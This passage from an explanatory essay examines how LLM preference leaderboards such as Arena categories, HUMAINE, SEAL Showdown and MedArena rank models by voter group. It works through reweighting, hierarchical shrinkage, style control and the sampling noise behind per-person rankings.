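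The categories' rankings also contain chance errors, since the smallest category has only about 2% of the votes, and the simulation treats those errors as real differences in taste. The result also depends on how the categories are drawn. *Pluralistic Leaderboards Explorer*, an independent reimplementation, used 20,000 votes from the same release and 12 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in nine of them. The Bradley-Terry ranking's highest stability ratio was 0.69, well within the limit, but the version of the new method that builds up sets of increasing size violated the condition, reaching 1.14 when φ was 0.9.

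### The case for a single ranking

In an ordinary ranking, the higher-rated of two models is expected to win more often when they are compared. A ranking designed for representation loses this property. In the example with six models, it might put F third, although 60% of people prefer C, D and E to F. Readers who need only one model could easily misinterpret that position. This kind of ranking is more useful to a company that wants to offer its staff three models and let each person choose.

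An overall ranking also uses every vote, which matters most for languages with few votes. For a Thai speaker, the overall ranking may be a more reliable guide than one based on a few hundred Thai votes, unless a test on new votes shows that the Thai ranking predicts them better.

Publishing many rankings also gives companies more results to choose from, much as testing several private variants does. With 389 rankings, many of them based on few votes, a mediocre model could come first in several by luck.

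## HUMAINE, SEAL Showdown and MedArena: rankings by who is voting

The language of a prompt is only a rough guide to who wrote it. Three newer platforms have more information about their voters. HUMAINE recruits people by age, ethnicity and politics, SEAL Showdown records its voters' countries, education and professions, and MedArena is for clinicians only.

### What a platform can do when it knows its voters

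A platform that records who cast each vote can distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B. This could be because 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or because everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A each time. The win-rate matrix is the same in both cases. But if each person judges the same two answers twice, some weeks apart, their two votes will always match in the first case and only 52% of the time in the second (0.6² + 0.4²). Separate rankings for different people would help only in the first case.

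The platform can also reweight votes to match a population. In this invented example, younger people cast most of the votes:

| Age | Votes | Share of votes | Share of population | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 800 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 45 and over | 200 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

A's win rate across all votes is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. Weighted by population, it is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%, so B leads.

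Each older person's vote now counts six times as much as a younger person's. This raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points, as if only about 500 people had voted. A's clear lead has gone, but the 48% is too close to 50% to show that B is more popular in the population. Reweighting also assumes that the older people who voted resemble those who didn't, and the votes can't show whether that is true.

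### Recruiting voters by group

HUMAINE is a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) covers 23,404 participants and 28 models. The participants came from 22 groups in the US and the UK, each defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and each group made 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall.

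Only 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Ordinary conversations may give people little reason to judge trust. In Prolific's 2026 follow-up, *The State of HUMAINE*, a single factor explains 65% of the variation in the five answers, so people mostly record one general impression.

The 119,890 answers in the original data amount to about 24,000 comparisons, roughly one per participant. They can show differences between groups but provide little evidence of whether individuals are consistent.

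### How a hierarchical model treats small groups

HUMAINE's statistical model gives each AI model a baseline score θ, plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. For a particular voter,

advantage of i over j = θ_i − θ_j + (u_i − u_j)/√3

where u is the sum of the three adjustments. Davidson's tie formula turns this advantage into chances of a win, a tie and a loss, with e^(2 × advantage) wins per loss. If the baseline gap is 0.10, i wins 55% of decisive votes. For a voter whose adjustments favour j by 0.26, the advantage is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, and i wins only 47.5%.

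Estimating every adjustment from one group's votes alone would produce large errors in small groups. A hierarchical model therefore pulls each group towards the average, and pulls small groups harder. In terms of win rates, this is approximately

group's estimate = average + w × (group's own win rate − average)

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the group's win rate and τ is how much groups typically differ. Suppose a model wins 52% of battles on average but 62% in each of two groups, and τ is 3 points:

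| Votes in the group | Standard error | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 26% | 54.6% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 90% | 61.0% |

The earlier example of borrowing votes for SQL used the same formula, but the analyst had to guess the typical difference, τ, which a hierarchical model estimates from the data. If the win rates of many 100-vote groups have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and chance alone would produce 5, the true differences have a standard deviation of √(5.8² − 5²), or about 3. If the groups vary no more than chance would produce, τ is close to zero and every group's estimate is close to the average. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, compares τ to a volume control. Because the model pulls estimates toward the average, a small group with truly unusual preferences will look more ordinary than it is.

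The model also assumes that the three adjustments add up, so being over 55 has the same effect on Democrats as on Republicans. Petrova and colleagues checked this with tie rates. Combinations of traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups, and the largest deviation from addition was 8.5 points. But some combinations had very few votes. With 26 votes and a true tie rate of 10%, the standard error is 6 points, so chance could explain much of the deviation. Tie rates also don't show whether the adjustments add up for the choice between models, which is what the ranking depends on.

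To represent the whole population, HUMAINE weights the adjustments by census shares. It calculates each model's "winshare", which is its chance of winning plus half its chance of a tie, summed over all opponents. With 28 models, the maximum is 27 and the average is 13.5. A model with a 60% chance of winning and a 10% chance of a tie against every opponent would score 27 × 0.65 = 17.55. Winshare is therefore the average win rate multiplied by the number of opponents, calculated from fitted probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

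### Age changed the ranks most

On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Chance can change the order of models that are nearly tied, but the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered more than the other traits.

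The age differences may still come from what participants discussed. They chose their own topics, and the statistical model has no term for topic. If younger people asked more often for the kind of help that Magistral gives well, it would rank higher among them even if all age groups had the same tastes.

Khalaf and colleagues also applied their robust lottery to HUMAINE's ethnic groups. As it had with languages on Arena, the lottery raised the worst-served group's win rate on held-out votes. On Arena, it also cut the gap between training and test win rates from about 6 points to 2, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from averaging out chance errors.

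By June 2026, HUMAINE had 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, and Prolific concluded that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. This figure refers to things such as how much people write in their comments, not which model they prefer. Even if it applied to votes, 1% would not be negligible. If a model wins 55% of battles in one half of the population and 45% in the other, group membership explains 1% of the variance in single votes (0.05²/0.25), but the model's rating differs by 70 points between the halves, enough to move it many places in the ranking.

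A participant's earlier votes made it noticeably easier to predict whether that person would declare a tie, but when an AI judge also saw the person's past reasoning, its accuracy at picking the winner rose by only about a point. Prolific's best predictions from the conversation were right 66% of the time. Personal taste, inconsistency or qualities of the answers that the researchers did not measure could explain the other 34%. Separating taste from inconsistency would require asking people to repeat the same comparisons, which Prolific has not yet done.

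Prolific also sorted votes by how the verdicts on the four qualities related to the overall choice. In 42% of votes, almost all the verdicts agreed, while in 17% at least one contradicted the overall choice. Win rates between the most frequently compared models differed by 25 to 40 points across these patterns, far more than across demographic groups. The comparison is unfair, though, because the patterns are calculated from the votes themselves, whereas a voter's age is known before the vote.

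### SEAL Showdown: votes inside ordinary chats

Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. The voters are contributors to Scale's data work who have free access to many models in a chat application. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application sometimes offers a comparison during a conversation. The user can decline before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the current model and another model both reply anonymously, and the conversation continues from the answer the user prefers.

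This tests models on questions people were asking anyway, but the user has often chosen the current model, which also wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI therefore adds a term to its Bradley-Terry regression for whether a model is the current one. Because the term is the same for all models, it can't correct for some models having more loyal users than others.

The regression also has style control for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. These are the ranks of selected models, with ties allowed:

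| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Slower answers won more often, as slower runs did on DSArena. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 drops five places when the regression adjusts for loading time alone. But slower answers may also be better, so this adjustment may remove deserved credit.

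Prompt difficulty affected the same comparison. Scale AI had a language model sort prompts into five difficulty levels, from primary school questions to Olympiad problems. In direct battles between Claude models with and without extended thinking, the thinking versions did better on the two hardest levels, but thinking made little difference on easier prompts. Most prompts were at level three or below, so this advantage hardly affected the overall ranking.

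### Results by age, region and education

*Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) reports that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50 and tied with Claude among younger users, while Gemini joined the tie among those over 50. This fits HUMAINE's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. But Scale AI ranks models as tied when their intervals overlap, which is more likely in small groups because their intervals are wider. Only 7.4% of users were 55 or older. Gemini also joined the tie for first place in Africa and Oceania, the two continents with the fewest users. Small group size could therefore explain all three of Gemini's ties.

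The report describes the voters' education but gives no ranking by education. People with a high school education or less made up 5.1% of users, so their ranking would be imprecise. Scale AI says that more than half of users have an advanced or professional degree, but most of them are in its "professional" category, which includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Comparing the categories would therefore mix education with employment.

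Scale AI and Prolific both have a commercial interest in these results, because both gain if developers decide that anonymous votes aren't enough. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes Scale AI as a data-labelling startup, and Sacra's *Prolific Builds Human Evaluation Platform* argues that HUMAINE lets Prolific influence how AI teams compare models instead of just selling them responses. Prolific publishes its data, so others can test its claims, but Scale AI keeps the votes behind its ranking private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't recalculate the ranking.

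### Profession and topic measured together

People in different professions ask different things, so a ranking by profession reflects both who is voting and what they asked. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, tried to separate these two effects using 108,176 prompts from Showdown battles. They compared a regression that ignored profession with one that let the models' scores vary by profession.

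The usual statistic for such a comparison is twice the gain in log-likelihood. It was 393, and fell to 305 when the regressions also included the topic of the prompt. The second regression had 209 extra parameters, which would raise the statistic by about 209 even if profession made no difference. Subtracting 209 leaves 184 without topic and 96 with it, so topic accounts for roughly half of the apparent effect of profession.

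The remaining effect is statistically clear but small. If the test used all 108,176 battles, an excess of 184 means that profession typically changes a win rate by about 2 points, and an excess of 96 means a change of about 1.5 points. Gu and colleagues don't report an equivalent figure for topic. In the 2024 data, Llama 3's win rates on hard prompts and on the rest differed by about 10 points, but this was only one model, which analysts had singled out for study.

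Even the 1.5 points may partly reflect differences in prompts, because people in different professions ask different questions within the same topic. Healthcare workers asked more about surgery and psychiatric treatment, and other users more about sleep and exercise. In 32,535 coding battles, all four versions of Claude 4.5 had higher ratings with software engineers than with other users. But engineers asked more about infrastructure and security, so the gap might not come from their better judgment of code. To isolate the voter's effect, engineers and other users would have to judge the same answers, as the graduate students did when they re-judged Arena battles.

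A model's rank can change a lot when both the voters and the prompts differ. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second of 12 on DSArena, where people bring data to analyse, but 38th of 54 on HUMAINE, according to Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*. Fewer than 3% of HUMAINE's conversations were about technical assistance. The HUMAINE rank is approximate, because the roughly 1,100 comparisons per new model can place it in a tier but not at an exact position.

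### MedArena: clinicians' votes on their own questions

MedArena checks the credentials of US clinicians before they vote. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, analysed 1,571 votes from 357 users on 12 models, which is about 24 votes per pair. The ranking is correspondingly imprecise, as these ratings and 95% intervals for six of the models show:

| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted for style |
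|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,139 (1,102–1,187) | 1,093 (1,044–1,146) |
| GPT-4o | 1,119 (1,081–1,149) | 1,110 (1,075–1,150) |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar (Perplexity) | 1,041 (999–1,079) | 1,051 (1,007–1,094) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,031 (986–1,096) | 1,023 (971–1,077) |
| o3-mini | 1,011 (979–1,042) | 1,022 (986–1,067) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 (834–943) | 932 (869–997) |

The paper's text also ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro second, but its rating tables omit the model, apparently because it had too few votes.

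The paper concludes that adjusting for style hardly affects the ranking, since ratings with and without the adjustment have a correlation of 0.96. But after the adjustment, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points and first place, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50. These changes are no larger than the error bars, so the data can't show whether the order at the top depends on style.

Bold text had a coefficient of 0.63, so one standard deviation more bold text raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 65%. Lists had a coefficient of −0.40. Bold text and lists often appear together, so the regression may not separate their effects well. Their combined effect is much smaller than 0.63.

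Clinicians tended to choose longer answers. The median length was 4,386 characters for the answers they preferred and 3,804 for the others. Length had no statistically significant effect in the regression, which also accounts for the models and the other style features. However, the interval for its coefficient runs from −0.07 to 0.32, which includes the 0.25 that LMSYS found on Arena, so the result doesn't show that clinicians care less about length than Arena's visitors do.

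Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy, and a tenth references. The most common reason varied with the task. It was clear presentation for explaining things to patients and detail for documentation. People who write a comment may have stronger opinions than those who don't, and some clinicians may choose the more accurate answer without saying so.

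The results by medical specialty are too sparse to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in neurology with 8 wins in 13 battles, so its win rate there has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also picked the top model in each specialty after seeing the votes, so the top models' win rates are probably too high.

MedArena shows what clinicians prefer on clinical questions. Because nobody else voted on the same answers, it can't show whether voters' medical training changes the ranking.

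### One ranking per person

*Personalized Benchmarking* ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry and 0.43 using Elo. Each user cast at least 25 votes and wrote 59 different prompts on average.

Sampling noise would keep the correlation low even if everyone had the same preferences. With 59 votes, each model appears in about six battles, so its win rate has a standard error of about 20 points. If the models' true average win rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones is roughly 12/√(12² + 20²), or about 0.5. The Elo result is close to that, so it is weak evidence that users' preferences differ.

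The Bradley-Terry result is lower than this calculation would predict, but it comes from the same votes as the Elo correlation. If people's preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should also be near zero. More likely, Bradley-Terry scores become extreme with so few votes, whereas Elo moves ratings only in small steps.

The researchers also tried to predict users' ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. With Elo ratings, their error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average rating for everyone, and with Bradley-Terry ratings it was 12% lower. But they tested this on only 18 users and had used the same 18 to choose the network's design, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.

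A hierarchical model would suit individuals as well as groups. After a person has judged six battles per AI model, each win rate from their votes has a standard error of 20 points. If personal differences are typically 5 points, the hierarchical model would give that person's own win rates a weight of only 6%.
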